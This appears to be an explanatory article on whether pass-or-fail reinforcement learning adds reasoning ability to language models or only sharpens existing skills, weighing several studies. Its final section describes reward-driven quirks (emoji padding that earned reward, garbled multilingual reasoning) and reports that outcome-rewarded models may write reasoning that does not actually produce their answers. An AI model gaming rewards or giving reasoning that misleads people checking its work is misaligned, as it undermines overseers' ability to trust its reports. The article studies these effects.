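Researchers disagree about whether a pass-or-fail reward can teach a model anything new. The reward can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced. It may therefore make existing abilities more reliable without adding any, an effect often called sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, argues for this view. Trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up with or overtook them when each had many.

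For example, suppose the original model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.01%, because the model's answers have become less varied. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only about a 2.5% chance of solving B.

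Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report evidence for sharpening in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem, and its score on a test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Nearly every problem they tried this way raised the score by about 30 points or more. One of them was about wind pressure on a sail, and the model could already do nearly all of it before training. A single problem can't contain the methods for hundreds of others. Some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the right format. Rewarding varied output, with no reward for correct answers, also raised the score by 27 points.

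DELTA is evidence for the other side. The model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle, in a language it had never seen. The original model may have been able to solve them very occasionally. If the researchers made 128 attempts at each of their 100 test puzzles, 12,800 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of about 0.02%. Even then, training made the method usable in practice, because the original model would have needed thousands of attempts per success.

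The model's skills also carried over to some new tasks. After training on simple bouncing-ball simulations, it could write programs that combined features it had practised separately, with success rates of 60% to 70% on several combinations. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as arranging a perfectly repeating path.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a model before and after training, which raised its success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones, which happened about 4% of the time. This raised the original model's success rate to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the full gain. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained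 model did, produced 35% of the gain.

The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it. This supports the view that training draws on existing abilities. But making the original model favour its own most likely answers didn't consistently improve its results on these problems, so that kind of sharpening isn't a sufficient explanation. Training also reduced variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

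Cai and colleagues tested whether a little outside help could extend what a model can solve. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, ordinary pass-or-fail training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but the results varied widely. One model's share rose from 12% to 37% on one set, while another's fell from 74% to 55% on a different set.

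In each of three rounds, they then gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and then trained it with the pass-or-fail reward on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed on a problem, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell by only 188 because 38 that had been solvable no longer were. Some changes in both directions are probably luck, since another 256 attempts by the same model would also give slightly different results.

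The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A pass-or-fail reward can't teach a model to solve a problem if no attempt at it, or at anything related, ever succeeds. If something else produces the first successes, the same reward can turn a nearly absent ability into a reliable one. Those first successes came from partial credit or related puzzles in DELTA, and from a teacher in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Whether the resulting ability counts as new depends partly on whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as new. The models in DELTA and in Zhang and Cai's experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

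### How far the comparison with robots goes

Padding an answer with emoji is similar to a robot's learned flailing. It earned reward, so more training made it worse, even though it looks aimless. Wang and colleagues saw a different odd behaviour in a model trained only on the sail problem. After about 1,400 training steps, its reasoning about that problem became long, unreadable text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. It still got the right answer, and its reasoning on other problems stayed readable. The reward depended only on the answer, so the gibberish barely reduced it, much like the arm movements of the humanoid that was rewarded mainly for speed.

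*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for its answers may write reasoning that doesn't clearly lead to the answer or has little influence on it. Even reasoning that looks sensible could therefore mislead a person who reads it to check the model's work.

Repeated characters can have a different cause. When Prakash and Buvanesh used the method that encourages varied answers, almost every attempt failed. The updates pushed the model strongly away from what it had written, with almost no successes to move it towards, and its output broke down. The repetition earned no reward and was not useful exploration.

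The comparison with the robots fails for the start of training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning traditionally assumes an agent with no prior knowledge of its task. The robots' first movements were close to random, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. If it chose each token at random from 100,000 options, it would produce a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts on average. Instead, its early mistakes are mostly readable attempts at a solution, and some attempts succeed. Pass-or-fail rewards can therefore work for a language model on a task where random actions would almost never earn a reward. The factory puzzles show that this advantage disappears when the task is unfamiliar enough.

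Language models are also easier to restart. A program can save an unfinished answer and have the model complete it a hundred times, which is how some methods estimate the value of a step. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this is generally impossible with a robot, which can't be restored to a saved state the way a game of Montezuma's Revenge can.
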